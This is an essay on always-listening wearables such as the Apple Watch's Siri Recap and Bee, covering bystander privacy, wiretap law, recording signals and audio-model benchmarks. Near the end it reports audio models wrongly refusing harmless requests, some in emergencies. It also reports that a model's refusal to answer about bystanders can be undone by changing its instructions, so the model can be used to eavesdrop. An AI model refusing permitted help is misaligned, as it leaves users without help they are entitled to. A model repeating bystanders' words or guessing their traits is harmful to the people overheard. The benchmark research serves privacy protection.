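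The capability test gives companies a legal reason to build strong technical protections. Illston cites a case against Salesforce in which the first complaint failed to show that the company could use customers' chats for anything except delivering them to its client. The plaintiffs succeeded after adding details about AI training. If Apple's and Bee's servers really prevent employees from reading or reusing conversations, both companies have a better argument that they are only tools. A promise not to look would be a weaker defense, because under this test it doesn't matter whether the company has used its access.

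### Applying the law to a watch in a café

In Joseph Cox's café test, his watch summarized both his own chat with the barista and the barista's conversations with other customers.

| Law | The wearer talks to the barista | The barista talks to other customers |
|---|---|---|
| Federal | Lawful with the wearer's consent, unless the purpose is criminal or tortious | No participant has consented, so it depends on intent and on whether the speakers could expect not to be intercepted |
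| California, section 632 | The barista must consent if the conversation is confidential, which is unlikely across a counter | Everyone talking must consent if the conversation is confidential |
| Washington | The barista must consent if the conversation is private | Everyone talking must consent if the conversation is private |

One-party and all-party consent rules differ only when some, but not all, of the people in a conversation have agreed to its interception. If nobody has agreed, a one-party rule gives the device's wearer no more permission than an all-party rule. The claim that summarizing strangers' conversations is legal in a one-party state is therefore wrong, or at least needs another argument.

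The best argument that listening in a café is legal is that the speakers couldn't expect privacy. A customer who talks loudly about holiday plans at the counter would have trouble proving that they could. Two people speaking quietly at a corner table would have a better case, particularly if a watch picked up words that its wearer couldn't make out. Under California's definition, they would probably lose if they could expect the next table to overhear. Federal law gives them a better chance, because people can expect a neighbor to overhear them without expecting a device to write down the conversation.

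The wearer's intent is also uncertain. At first, a wearer might believe that the watch summarizes only their own conversations. A wearer who leaves the setting on after reading several summaries of strangers' conversations knows that it will summarize more of them. The Act separately prohibits disclosing the contents of a conversation when the person disclosing them knows or has reason to know that it was illegally intercepted. A wearer who has read those summaries has reason to know where they came from, so sending one to a friend could be a second violation.

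Apple is in a similar position to Amazon, except that its own explanation may be used against it. It told Cox that Siri Recap summarizes whatever conversation is most audible to the wearer. A false wake is a malfunction, but picking up a clear conversation between strangers results from that design. If Apple releases the feature more widely without changing the design, it will be hard for the company to argue that it picked up such conversations by accident.

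The therapy session at Cox's home is a stronger case of illegal interception than anything in the café. People have the clearest expectation of privacy at home, and neither Cox's partner nor the therapist had agreed to a summary. Apple or a wearer might still argue that the capture was unintentional, but they could hardly argue that two people in therapy should have expected to be overheard.

### Processing speech without keeping a recording

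Deleting the audio, as Siri Recap does, isn't a complete legal defense.

Federal law prohibits acquiring the contents of a conversation, even if nothing is recorded. A 12-word summary of the guest's news includes the substance of what she said, so keeping only the summary wouldn't make an illegal interception legal. A buffer that overwrites itself is a less clear case. If a wearer never presses the button for Live Rewind, nobody learns what the buffer contained, and it seems a stretch to say that anyone acquired it. A wake-word detector is even easier to defend, since it outputs only a yes or a no.

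California's section 632 is more open to dispute because it refers to an "amplifying or recording device", and a company could argue that software that produces only text is neither. But the watch has to store sound briefly to transcribe it, and the section covers eavesdropping as well as recording. A word-for-word transcript also serves most of the same purposes as a recording. In Ribas, the court was concerned about an unannounced listener, "whether that auditor be a person or mechanical device", although the case involved a phone call.

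Washington's statute covers devices designed to "record or transmit", so it may cover an Apple Watch that sends sound to an iPhone. A company may not avoid the statute by processing all sound on the user's own devices. The plaintiffs in Garner argued that sending a command to Amazon was different from recording it on the speaker. Judge Lasnik answered that what mattered was whether the person had consented to the recording, not where Amazon made or processed it.

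Software that only recognizes sounds has a much better defense under all three laws. A smoke alarm isn't a communication between people, and a label such as "cough" or "running water" doesn't contain anything anybody said.

### New Hampshire's review and the European approach

*State Attorneys General Are Looking Into Apple Watch's Always Listening AI Features* (Cox, 2026) reports that the Data Privacy Unit of New Hampshire's Department of Justice is "actively reviewing" the watch's Siri Recap and Live Rewind features and has contacted Apple. The Illinois attorney general's office encouraged affected consumers to file complaints, and California's didn't respond. New Hampshire's is the only confirmed review, despite the plural in the headline, and the state hasn't accused Apple of breaking the law.

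New Hampshire is a good place to test the question because its wiretap law requires everyone's consent. A participant who records without it can face a misdemeanor charge, and someone who records other people's conversation without any participant's consent can face a more serious one. State officials can also ask Apple for technical records that no café customer could get. Those records might show, for example, how often the watch summarizes a conversation in which its wearer never spoke.

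The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation applies to information about identifiable people, whether or not anyone has intercepted a conversation. A company that decides how to use a guest's words needs a legal basis, generally has to tell her, and may have to give her a copy or delete them. Health information has extra protection. The regulation exempts individuals acting for purely personal or household purposes. This probably covers a friend's private notes about a dinner, but not the company processing those notes. The EU's highest court has read the exemption narrowly, ruling in Ryneš (2014) that it didn't cover a home security camera filming a public street. Germany also makes it a crime, with up to three years in prison, to record another person's private speech without authorization, even if the person recording is part of the conversation.

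### What a lawful recording can still do to the guest

Suppose the friend lives in New York, where her own consent is enough. She can record the guest without mentioning the wristband, keep the transcript for years and ask Bee about it. The Wiretap Act's limits on using and disclosing a conversation wouldn't help the guest, because the friend recorded it legally. Another privacy law might apply if she published the news, but probably not if she only reread it.

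The Act also does little to protect information other than what people said, such as a log of the guest's visits. Illinois's biometric law may protect her voiceprint, but she would have no similar claim in most other states.

Even a guest with a good claim may never learn she has one, and deleting the audio removes evidence she could use in court. The Garner plaintiffs couldn't sue as a class partly because they couldn't count how often Amazon had recorded each of them.

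Protection may also shrink as these devices become more common. Tesoriero lost part of her claim once she knew what Alexa could do. If half the customers in a café wore watches that summarized conversation, a court might decide that nobody there could reasonably expect to avoid them. Companies could then benefit legally from getting people used to being recorded. Courts could prevent this by asking whether a person had a realistic chance to refuse, not just whether they knew about the device.

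All-party consent at least requires somebody to mention the device, but it doesn't control what happens to the transcript afterward. In Washington, the friend could announce at the start of dinner that her wristband was transcribing. If the guest didn't object, to avoid making a scene, and went on to mention her biopsy, the friend would have complied with the state's wiretap law. The next morning, the guest could ask her to delete the transcript, but that law wouldn't require it.

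## How people nearby learn that a device is listening

When the guest tells her host and her friend about the biopsy, she expects them to remember it and perhaps ask about it the following week, but not to have her exact words three months later. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum built a theory of privacy, called contextual integrity, on expectations like these. In her account, people can share information without losing privacy if the sharing follows the norms of the setting. Someone who confides in a friend keeps her privacy unless the friend breaks those norms, for example by repeating the secret at work.

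Nissenbaum describes a flow of information by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the person it is about, the type of information, and the condition on which it is shared, which she calls the "transmission principle". In the kitchen, the guest is both the sender and the subject. She is telling two friends about her health, on the condition that they keep it to themselves. The friend's wristband adds Amazon's servers as a recipient. It also changes the condition, because the friend can now search and forward the guest's words. The guest knows of neither change and has behaved as she would at any other dinner.

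New technology creates a difficulty for the theory. *Contextual Integrity as a Gauge for Governing Knowledge Commons* notes that norms for digital assistants are only just emerging. Older norms, like the legal protection for private talk, could weaken as listening devices become common. Nissenbaum argues that a practice can be justified even if it breaks an old norm, and wrong even if it follows a new one, depending on whether it serves the purposes of the setting. Captions for a deaf guest serve those purposes because they let her join the conversation. A permanent transcript is harder to defend, since friends confide in each other partly because most talk is soon forgotten.

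### Surveys of owners and bystanders

Many owners don't understand their devices well enough to explain them to a guest. In *Alexa, Are You Listening?*, Lau, Zimmerman and Schaub (2018) had 17 smart speaker users keep a diary for a week and then interviewed them at home. Eleven users knew about the mute button, but only two had used it, one of them mainly to stop a child from playing with the speaker. Two others assumed that the button silenced the speaker's voice. No users wrote in their diaries about trying to avoid the microphone, and the six who reported false wakes found them funny.

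In *Privacy Attitudes of Smart Speaker Users*, Malkin, Deatrick and colleagues (2019) surveyed 116 owners through a browser extension that played them a few of their own stored recordings. 48% knew that Amazon and Google kept recordings indefinitely, and 56% didn't know they could review them. Participants judged that more than 10% of the recordings were accidental, compared with roughly 1% in the Garner figures, and that about 4% were mainly of a guest. Of the 52 people who wanted to delete at least one recording, four gave a guest's voice as a reason. That is too few to support a percentage, but it suggests that some owners think of their guests once a recording reminds them.

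In *Privacy Norms for Smart Home Personal Assistants*, Abdi, Zhan and colleagues (2021) applied contextual integrity by writing 120 scenarios that varied the type of information, the recipient and the conditions. Their 1,738 participants, about half of whom used voice assistants, each rated the acceptability of 24 scenarios on a five-point scale. When the recipient was a company or an agency, the ratings depended most on which one it was, then on the conditions. Advertising agencies received the lowest ratings.

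One of the conditions was that the person would be notified. In the researchers' statistical model, a scenario that stated a purpose and promised notice had a coefficient of −0.232, against −2.337 for one that stated a purpose but no condition. Notice therefore multiplied the odds that somebody found the flow acceptable by:

e^(2.337 − 0.232) ≈ 8.2

If 20% of people accepted a data flow with no condition, about 67% would accept it with notice. The real effect is probably smaller, because participants rated "no condition" in a list beside better alternatives and were more accepting of scenarios that didn't mention conditions at all. A right to review or delete the data raised acceptance slightly more than notice did.

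Those scenarios all concerned information about the person talking to the assistant, so nobody rated what happens to a guest's information. *Who Cares?* (Frik, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 761 Americans that used both the owner's and the bystander's perspective. Meng, Keküllüoğlu and Vaniea (2021) interviewed nine visitors and ten people who lived with a speaker for *Owning and sharing*, which argues that a speaker in a shared space makes every visitor an indirect user.

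Research on bystanders to wearables has mostly concerned glasses and headsets. For *In Situ with Bystanders of Augmented Reality Glasses* (2014), Denning, Dehlawi and Kohno interviewed 31 people in cafés about a device worn near them. Most were indifferent or negative, and some wanted the wearer to ask permission before recording. For *Privacy-Enhancing Technology and Everyday Augmented Reality* (2022), O'Hagan, Saeghe and colleagues surveyed 102 people about headsets and found that how much notice and consent they wanted depended on what the headset was doing and on their relationship with the wearer. A signal that looks the same for every function will therefore give some people too little information and bother others unnecessarily.

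### Six kinds of signal

A signal that a device is listening should reach everyone the microphone can pick up, ideally before they say anything private. It should also show them what the device will keep, though most signals can't do this.

| Signal | Who can perceive it | What it conveys | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Sighted people facing the device | A sensor is on | A sleeve or sticker hides it, and its meaning varies by product |
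| Chime | Hearing people close by | Something has just started | Latecomers miss it, and it sounds like any other alert |
| Screen animation | Anyone who can see the screen | A particular feature is running | The wearer turns their wrist, or the screen dims |
| Spoken notice | Anyone who hears and understands it | Whatever the wearer explains | The wearer forgets, or doesn't know what the device keeps |
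| Physical switch | Anyone who can see or touch it | The microphone is off | People mistrust it or don't know what it does |
| Broadcast to other devices | People whose phones can read it | Potentially what the device keeps, and for how long | It excludes people without phones and could produce too many alerts |

People often miss indicator lights. Portnoff, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Somebody's Watching Me?*, tested whether people noticed the light beside a laptop's webcam. About 45% did while working on the computer, but only 5% did while sitting in front of it and working on paper. A guest eating and talking near a listening device is more like the second group. A new symbol on the laptop's screen raised the figures to 93% and 59%, so better design can help a great deal, but a wristband without a screen can't display such a symbol.

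People who notice a device's light still have to know what it means. A Limitless pendant shows a white light when it is recording, and the Bee wristband that BGR described shows a green one. An Echo's light turns blue when it hears its wake word and red when its microphone is off. Since red means "recording" on many cameras, a guest could easily mistake a muted Echo for one that is recording her.

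An unlit indicator is also weak evidence that a device isn't recording. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1130* (2026), an analysis of a California bill, includes a letter from Consumer Reports about a woman who realized during a waxing appointment that the technician was wearing Meta glasses. The technician told her they weren't recording, but she couldn't check. *Newsom agrees smart glasses need privacy rules* (Sataua, 2026) reports that a white light on Meta's glasses flashes when the wearer takes a photo or video. Wearers can't turn it off in the settings, and newer models shut off the camera if something blocks the light. But Consumer Reports writes in its letter that some people charge as little as $60 to disable the light. And because the light signals photos and videos, its absence doesn't show that the microphone is off.

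A signal that a device is listening may not reach everyone its microphone picks up. Cox's watch summarized parts of a phone call that his partner took in another room. His partner wouldn't have seen a light on his wrist and probably wouldn't have heard a quiet chime. The person at the other end of the call could have learned about the watch only if somebody had told them.

People trust a physical switch more easily if they can see what it does. In an online experiment with 261 people, Ahmad et al. (2022) compared several ways to turn off a voice assistant's microphone and found that participants considered built-in physical controls more trustworthy than less tangible ones. Lau and colleagues heard similar views in their interviews, where one user preferred unplugging the speaker to pressing its mute button, "because I understand how electricity works". A switch that visibly disconnects the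 microphone would let a guest check that it is off, though the host would have to be willing to use it.

Broadcasting a notice to nearby phones is the least developed option. Since 2024, iPhones and Android phones have been able to warn people when an unfamiliar Bluetooth tracker seems to be moving with them. A wristband could similarly broadcast that it transcribes speech and keeps the text for 14 days. A guest's phone could show this notice and send back a request to pause.

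In a café with a dozen listening devices, a dozen alerts would be useless, so a bystander's phone should list the devices only when its owner asks. At a small dinner, the phone could give one alert. A device's broadcast shouldn't include its reason for listening, because that could reveal the wearer's disability.

### Live Rewind and Siri Recap

Apple gives bystanders a signal for one of its two transcription features. When the wearer activates Live Rewind, the watch plays a chime, even in silent mode or with headphones connected, and shows an animation and a microphone symbol. Apple says this is meant to alert people nearby. Siri Recap can summarize conversations all day, but as Rijo points out, it gives people nearby no cue. It notifies only the wearer, when a schedule turns it on or off. Apple asks wearers to "be mindful of those around you".

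The chime gives better notice than a light on a wrist, because the guest can hear it without looking. But it comes after the 15 seconds of her speech that the watch is about to show as text. She can still ask what the sound was and object if the friend wants to save the text. Unsaved text soon disappears, so late notice does little harm here.

Apple may have decided that exact words need a louder signal than a summary. This makes sense for a single sentence, but Siri Recap can take notes on a whole dinner. A guest who has learned to recognize the chime might wrongly take silence to mean that the watch isn't processing her words.

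Siri Recap could play a chime when it detects a conversation after half an hour of quiet. Wearers would find this annoying, and some would turn the feature off, but without a signal the people around them lose privacy without knowing it. The chime would also help the wearer. In the café, Cox would have heard it while he was typing and could have turned the feature off before it summarized the barista's other conversations.

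### When notice isn't consent

Suppose the friend explains the wristband as soon as she arrives. The guest then knows about it but has few good choices. If she objects, she has to ask a friend to take off a new gadget in front of their host, which may sound like an accusation. If she leaves, she misses dinner. If she stays and keeps quiet about the biopsy, she loses the support she might have come for, and the friend could easily mistake her silence for agreement.

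People with less power find it even harder to refuse. A cleaner who asks an employer to unplug a speaker may worry about losing the job, and a child can't choose another home. Repeated notices also lose their effect. Tran (2026), in *This Encounter is Being Recorded*, writes that people have heard the standard warning on business calls so often that they no longer notice it, and that they consent tacitly by staying on the line.

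Consent means more if the friend texts before dinner to ask whether she can wear the wristband, because the guest then has time to think and can decline in private. The friend should also say that the device keeps a transcript, since "it helps me remember things" could describe anything from a reminder to a word-for-word record. If the guest doesn't reply, the wristband should stay off.

Devices could make it easier to object later. Anyone in the room should be able to say a phrase such as "stop taking notes" and have the device pause and delete the last few minutes. The device wouldn't need to recognize the speaker's voice. A prankster could misuse this, but the wearer would lose only some notes. If a deaf person is wearing captioning glasses, the phrase should stop the glasses from saving captions but not from displaying them.

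Abdi and colleagues mention a more drastic option, a wearable jammer that disables nearby microphones. It would give a guest control without anyone's cooperation, but it could also block a phone call or the captions another guest relies on. It also makes guests responsible for protecting themselves from equipment other people chose to bring.

A sensible rule is to ask for more permission as the device keeps more. A caption that disappears or a reminder to call on Thursday needs no permission, but a full transcript needs a clear yes from everyone in the conversation. One reasonable objection to asking for consent at all is that people have always been free to remember a conversation and write about it in a diary. Apple compares Siri Recap's summaries to notes somebody might jot down afterward. The comparison works fairly well for a short note about the wearer's own conversation, but less well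 for software that takes notes on nearly everything, including remarks the wearer didn't hear.

### California's SB 1130

In August 2026, California's legislature passed a bill by State Senator Eloise Gómez Reyes to require recording signals on wearable devices, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 30. GovBuddy's *SB 1130* (2026) gives the final text, which would have banned the sale of wearable recording devices in California from 2028 without a light, sound or other indicator "sufficiently prominent so that a reasonable person in the vicinity would be alerted". This standard is better than simply requiring a light, because companies would have had to consider whether people notice the indicator.

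The bill would also have made it a crime to disable an indicator. Wearers would have needed explicit consent to capture somebody's voice or image in any part of a business where people can reasonably expect privacy, such as a changing room. That rule wouldn't have applied in a private kitchen, so the guest would have depended on the indicator.

Under the bill, whether a device had to signal depended on the definition of "capture", which was collecting sound or video of another person and either storing it or transmitting it to any other person. "Temporary processing" didn't count if the device neither stored the sound nor transmitted it to somebody else. This exemption was useful because, without it, a watch waiting for "Hey Siri" might have needed to signal all day, and people would soon have ignored the signal.

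But the definition covered only sound and video, not text. A device could have transcribed the guest's news, deleted the sound and kept the transcript for years, and the definition would not have counted this as capturing.

Siri Recap, which summarizes conversation all day, would probably have avoided the indicator rule this way, because the watch sends sound only to the wearer's own phone and Apple's servers receive condensed text. The Apple Watch itself would still have counted as a wearable recording device because it can record sound, so Apple would have needed an indicator for voice memos.

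Bee also keeps only text, but it first sends sound to Amazon's servers. California's Penal Code generally counts a corporation as a person, so this looks like transmission to "any other person" under the bill. Amazon could have replied that other parts of the bill say "person or entity", which might imply that "person" alone excludes companies. If that argument had failed, Bee would have needed an indicator because it transcribes on its servers, while a wristband that transcribed on the wearer's phone might not have needed one.

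The bill had two disability exemptions, one for hearing aids and communication devices and one for assistive technology that helps people with disabilities take part in daily life. A deaf customer could have used captioning glasses in a pharmacy's consultation room without getting explicit consent. As drafted, both exemptions applied to the criminal rules on recording and disabling indicators, but not to the rule for manufacturers, so companies would still have had to put an indicator on captioning glasses that captured sound. That seems a fair compromise, since the customer would keep the captions and the pharmacist would still get some notice.

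Newsom objected mainly to the bill's definition of a wearable recording device, which he considered too broad (Austin, 2026, *Newsom vetoes measure that would have penalized the use of smart glasses*). He wrote that including smartwatches and other common devices could cause "significant confusion and unintended consequences", though he agreed that reports of invasive uses "demand a legislative response". He also noted that California already prohibits recording people without consent in private places. TechNet, a trade group whose members include Meta, Google and Amazon, opposed the bill on similar grounds.

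The argument about existing law is a weak objection to the indicator rule. A law against secret recording punishes people who get caught, whereas an indicator could help somebody discover the recording. Newsom's objection to the definition was stronger, because the definition depended on what a device could do rather than what it was doing. But removing smartwatches would exempt the product that makes Siri Recap possible. A better bill would require a signal whenever a device keeps the content of other people's speech, in any form, for more than a minute or so. That would cover transcripts and summaries but not wake-word buffers or disappearing captions.

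The Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 410* (2026), which took effect on August 1, mentions transcription but covers only glasses. People who use recording glasses to video and record or transcribe a direct conversation must specifically notify everyone in it. Hutchinson, writing for the Louisiana Illuminator, reports that an earlier version required everyone's agreement, but its sponsor changed this to notice.

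The law exempts people in their own homes. If the dinner were in Louisiana, the friend would have to tell the guest about transcribing glasses, but the host could wear the same glasses without mentioning them. The law wouldn't apply to the friend's wristband. A guest who sued would also have to prove actual damages, which is difficult if the friend only kept the transcript.

### Asking permission

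An always-listening assistant could also ask before using what it hears. *Operationalizing Contextual Integrity* (CPS-VO, 2021), a research project's progress report, describes a study in which people chose voice assistant apps from a simulated store. The store's designs presented each app's permissions differently, for example by listing types of data or giving examples of what the app would collect. Over half of the participants gave privacy as a reason for preferring one design, but most didn't look at the permissions of the apps they installed. Only three participants (1.4%) thought both designs they saw protected privacy well enough.

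Permissions at installation also require people to predict conversations they haven't had yet. An alternative is a runtime permission, which the assistant requests when it is about to use something it has just heard. *Runtime Permissions for Privacy in Proactive Intelligent Assistants* (Malkin, Wagner and Egelman, 2022) tested this with 23 pairs of people, who talked to each other while a simulated assistant offered suggestions and asked for permission in different ways. Most participants liked the idea of the assistant and wanted control over their data, but generally cared more about avoiding interruptions than about controlling exactly what it heard.

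The interruptions could add up quickly. At the 20,000 words a day that Bee's engineer estimates for one wearer, and the television pace of 131 words a minute, a wearable hears about 150 minutes of talk. One request every five minutes would mean:

20,000 / 131 / 5 ≈ 30 requests a day

If three people had to answer each request, they would give about 90 answers in total. Most would soon agree without reading, so their permission would mean very little.

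Standing rules could settle most of these requests. A user might let the assistant save promises the user makes but never other people's health information. The assistant would then ask only about remarks that neither rule covered. If the rules settled nine requests in ten, about three a day would remain. The results from Abdi and colleagues suggest that companies could choose reasonable defaults based on the type of information and who would receive it.

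If the assistant asks for permission on the friend's phone, the friend decides whether it saves the date of the guest's biopsy result. The guest should decide, and she could if the assistant asked aloud. But "May I save the date of your biopsy result?" could embarrass her in front of the next person to walk in. "May I save that?" would be enough. If she doesn't answer, the assistant should delete what it heard, so that she doesn't have to interrupt her story to keep it private.

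## What an assistant should refuse to reveal

Suppose the assistant asks "May I save that?" and the guest says yes, thinking it means the date of her biopsy result. If the device keeps the recording, the friend can later ask it whether the guest sounded frightened, how old she is or who else was in the kitchen. The guest didn't agree to any of those questions, and nobody had thought of them when she spoke.

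An audio language model can answer questions about a sound because it takes the question as input along with the sound. *HearSay Benchmark* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains that an encoder turns the sound into lists of numbers, which the software joins to the words of the question. A language model then predicts an answer from the combined sequence. Since users can ask the model anything, its developers have to decide what it should refuse.

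### Four kinds of refusal

An assistant might refuse to identify a speaker, infer sensitive traits from a voice, repeat what a bystander said, or share one household member's secrets with another. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) divides privacy risks in much the same way.

These refusals protect different information. An assistant can repeat the guest's news from a transcript alone, but guessing her age or income depends mostly on the sound. When Wang and colleagues gave models transcripts instead of audio, the models guessed such traits worse than chance, so deleting the audio prevents most of that guessing. Whether to reveal a household secret depends on who is asking. The friend may reasonably ask when the guest's result is due, but a shared speaker shouldn't tell her husband.

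An assistant can also undo its refusal to name a speaker by describing them. *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective* (2026) tested how far traits inferred from speech narrow down who is talking. The combination of traits was unique for 31.9% of the speakers in its data. If the assistant describes "a woman of about sixty with a Scottish accent", anyone who knows the guest list can tell who she is.

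### SH-Bench

*Protecting Bystander Privacy via Selective Hearing in Audio LLMs* (Zhan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduced SH-Bench, the most direct test of whether models repeat bystanders' speech. It contains 3,968 recordings, each mixing a main speaker with a bystander, and about 77,000 questions. Most of this material is for training. The test uses 200 recordings and 2,000 questions, and half of the questions are about the bystander.

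For 100 of the test recordings, pairs of volunteers read scripts set in a coffee shop, a gym, a shared living area, public transit or a waiting room. The bystander's lines often included private matters such as health. The researchers made the other 100 from recorded meetings by mixing a short stretch of one person's speech, made 10 decibels quieter, into a longer stretch of another's. Every question has five possible answers, including a version of "I don't know".

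Each model answers in two modes. In general mode, it should answer every question correctly. In selective mode, the instructions describe the main speaker and tell the model to listen only to that person. It should still answer questions about the main speaker, but choose "I don't know" for questions about the bystander. This produces four accuracies, which Zhan and colleagues combine into a score called Selective Efficacy (SE). It is their harmonic mean:

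SE = 4 / (1/main general + 1/main selective + 1/bystander general + 1/bystander selective)

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, this is:

4 / (1/0.973 + 1/0.970 + 1/0.655 + 1/0.592) ≈ 0.758

A harmonic mean is low if any one of the accuracies is low, so a model can't score well by refusing everything. Llama-Omni 2 chose "I don't know" for 87% of the bystander questions in selective mode, but it also got two-thirds of the main speaker's questions wrong. The ordinary average of its accuracies would be 58%, while its SE, the harmonic mean, is 34%.

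| System | SE | Bystander, selective | Bystander, general | Main speaker, selective | Main speaker, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-Audio-2-mini, fine-tuned | 91.7% | 96.1% | 81.0% | 94.3% | 97.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-Omni 7B, fine-tuned | 90.2% | 93.8% | 82.0% | 92.7% | 93.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.8% | 59.2% | 65.5% | 97.0% | 97.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-Omni 3B | 69.0% | 54.7% | 53.1% | 95.6% | 96.2% |
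| Voice separation, then Whisper and GPT-4o | 65.9% | 49.1% | 50.7% | 97.2% | 96.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-Omni 7B | 63.9% | 47.6% | 48.2% | 95.5% | 96.0% |
| Kimi-Audio 7B | 59.4% | 31.4% | 67.4% | 96.3% | 96.9% |
| GPT-4o audio preview | 56.1% | 44.5% | 43.2% | 84.4% | 72.3% |
| Step-Audio-2-mini | 56.1% | 31.5% | 54.7% | 93.7% | 94.2% |
| Llama-Omni 2 14B | 34.0% | 87.0% | 15.3% | 32.9% | 95.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best SE of the systems that weren't fine-tuned, but in selective mode it still answered about 41% of the questions it should have declined. Some of those answers were probably wrong, which protects the bystander's secret but may start a false rumor. Without a description of the main speaker, Gemini declined 45.6% of the bystander questions, down from 59.2%. A wristband wouldn't usually have such a description, because the researchers based it on what the speaker went on to say.

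The scores for bystander questions can also be too generous to a model that hears poorly, since "I don't know" counts as correct whether the model withheld the words or failed to make them out. Removing that option separates the two cases and leaves four choices, with a 25% chance of guessing right. Under this test, Qwen-2.5-Omni 7B answered 63.1% of bystander questions correctly in general mode and 61.5% in selective mode, so telling it to ignore the bystander had almost no effect on how much it could reveal.

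### What fine-tuning changed

Zhan and colleagues then trained two of the models to refuse, using a method they call Bystander Privacy Fine-Tuning. They used the 3,768 training recordings and about 75,000 questions. Each question came with two sets of instructions, one to answer it and the other to refuse if it concerned the bystander. The training changed only a small set of weights added to the language model.

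Fine-tuning raised the share of bystander questions that Step-Audio-2-mini declined from 31.5% to 96.1%. (The paper's abstract reports a 47-point gain over Gemini, but the scores differ by 37 points.) The fine-tuned model also refused 96% of open-ended questions about the bystander, but only 1% of those about the main speaker. This large improvement took little training, and it shows that a model can withhold information about bystanders and still answer questions about the main speaker.

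But the audio encoder still passes the bystander's words to the language model. With "I don't know" removed from the choices, the fine-tuned Step-Audio was right only 28% of the time, close to guessing, while the fine-tuned Qwen was right 55% of the time. Both models also got much better at understanding bystanders in general mode, where Step-Audio's accuracy rose from 54.7% to 81.0%. Anyone who can change the instructions can therefore use these models to eavesdrop more effectively than before.

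The training also assumes a single main speaker, and Zhan and colleagues warn that it may fail when there is more than one. At a dinner for three, for example, the model would have to treat the guest as part of the friend's conversation while the friend is talking to her, but as a bystander when the guest takes a call in the hall.

### Guessing traits from a voice

For HearSay, Wang and colleagues collected about 22,000 clips, mostly from public lectures, and tested 13 models on inferring eight traits of the speakers. The open models got gender right 93% of the time on average. Qwen3-Omni-Flash was right about income 61% of the time, but no model reached 50% for health. The income result needs some caution because better-paid speakers may also have better microphones. *The Man Behind the Sound* (2025) reports average accuracy of 81% to 83% across 12 traits for two combinations of models,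 but its speakers were characters in television dramas. Actors exaggerate class and accent, and scripts supply other clues, so people talking at home should be harder to profile.

Most models answered these questions readily. Qwen3-Omni-Flash refused fewer than 2% of the questions about any trait. OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio refused every question about weight and 94% of those about income, but only 20% of those about health, which many people would consider more private.

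Written privacy instructions protect what people say better than what a model can infer from sound. In *AudioTrust*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models for private details spoken aloud, such as account numbers, and for traits the models could only infer from sound. Adding a privacy instruction raised the average refusal rate from 30% to 64% for spoken details, but only from 9% to 12% for inferred traits. In *HearSay*, a similar instruction made six models refuse nearly all questions about income, but they still answered more than 99% of those about gender.

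Refusing questions about a speaker's gender may not be right, since anyone in the room can hear whether a voice is high or low. Captions could distinguish two speakers as "higher voice" and "lower voice" without claiming anything about either person. The case for refusing is stronger for income, health and sexual orientation, because a listener wouldn't normally learn them from a voice, and a user has little use for a guess that is often wrong.

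### Secrets within a household

*VoxPrivacy* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a shared assistant keeps one person's secrets from another. In each test, a speaker confides something and someone later asks about it. In the easiest version, the speaker orders the assistant not to tell anyone. In the next, the speaker asks to keep it "between us", so the assistant should repeat it only to that speaker. In the hardest, the speaker gives no instruction, and the assistant has to recognize that a remark such as "I'm worried about my upcoming medical results" is private.

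| System, English tests | Told not to share | Told to keep it between us | No instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text model given correct speaker labels | 97.3% | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.4% | 76.1% | 66.3% |
| Kimi-Audio | 73.0% | 49.6% | 50.1% |
| Kimi-Audio, fine-tuned | 88.1% | 83.9% | 77.6% |

Guessing would score about 50% in the last two columns. Even a text model that always knew who was speaking made mistakes in 15% of the hardest cases, so better voice recognition won't solve the whole problem. Voice recognition also adds its own errors, and the fine-tuned model's accuracy on the "between us" test fell from 83.9% to 77.5% when the person asking sounded like the owner of the secret. Relatives often sound alike, so voices are especially hard to rely on in a family home.

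The paper rejects strict separation of users' histories because it would make a shared assistant less useful. That objection is fair for timers and shopping lists, but information about health, money and relationships could still go into a private account that opens only with its owner's phone or a code. The model can't reveal one person's secret to another if it doesn't receive that secret when the other person asks.

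The same group's *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems in newer models. Gemini 3 Pro performed best, but still revealed secrets to the wrong person about 36% of the time in English. The benchmark also reverses the usual bystander problem by having a user ask about something sensitive, such as a stigmatized diagnosis, while other people are audibly nearby. GPT-4o-Audio detected background voices in 57.5% of cases when asked directly, but took them into account in only 8.3% of its answers. Gemini 3 Pro did so 94.3% of the time, mostly by giving a warning and then answering anyway, which doesn't help much if the answer comes out of a loudspeaker. The assistant should pause or put the answer on the user's screen.

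### What developers have ruled out

OpenAI set some early limits in its 2024 system card for GPT-4o, a document describing the model's risks and safeguards. *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the card as saying that OpenAI trained the model to refuse to identify speakers by voice. The model was also meant to refuse "ungrounded inferences", such as a speaker's race, occupation or religious beliefs, and to hedge its answers about traits a listener might hear, such as an accent. This distinction is sensible because a recording offers some basis for saying that a speaker has a Scottish accent, but almost none for saying that she is a lawyer.

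Lin and colleagues found that GPT-4o refused to identify speakers or classify their ages, but it also refused to count how many people were talking. When asked whether two clips came from the same person, it refused much more often on some datasets than on others.

Companies' usage policies also set limits for customers. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 prohibits monitoring or profiling people without authorization, and classifying them by biometric data to infer sensitive attributes. It also bans inferring emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons. Google's generative AI policy of December 2024 prohibits tracking or monitoring people without their consent, and using biometrics without legally required consent. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 prohibits tracking a person's communications or emotional state without consent.

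These policies clearly cover secret surveillance, but they give less guidance when a wearer casually asks what someone at the next table said. They also depend on the customer to obey them or the company to notice a violation. Companies could help by publishing how their assistants should handle a few dozen such requests, along with how often the assistants wrongly answer and how often they wrongly refuse.

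### When refusals go too far

*AOR-Bench* (Yang, Chun and colleagues, 2026) measured wrongful refusals by combining alarming speech with background sounds that show it is harmless. For example, an order to cut off a head is harmless in a kitchen where somebody is preparing fish. On 500 such clips, 12 models wrongly refused between 18% and 66% of the time. GPT-Audio refused 59% of the clips set in emergencies, where a refusal could do the most damage.

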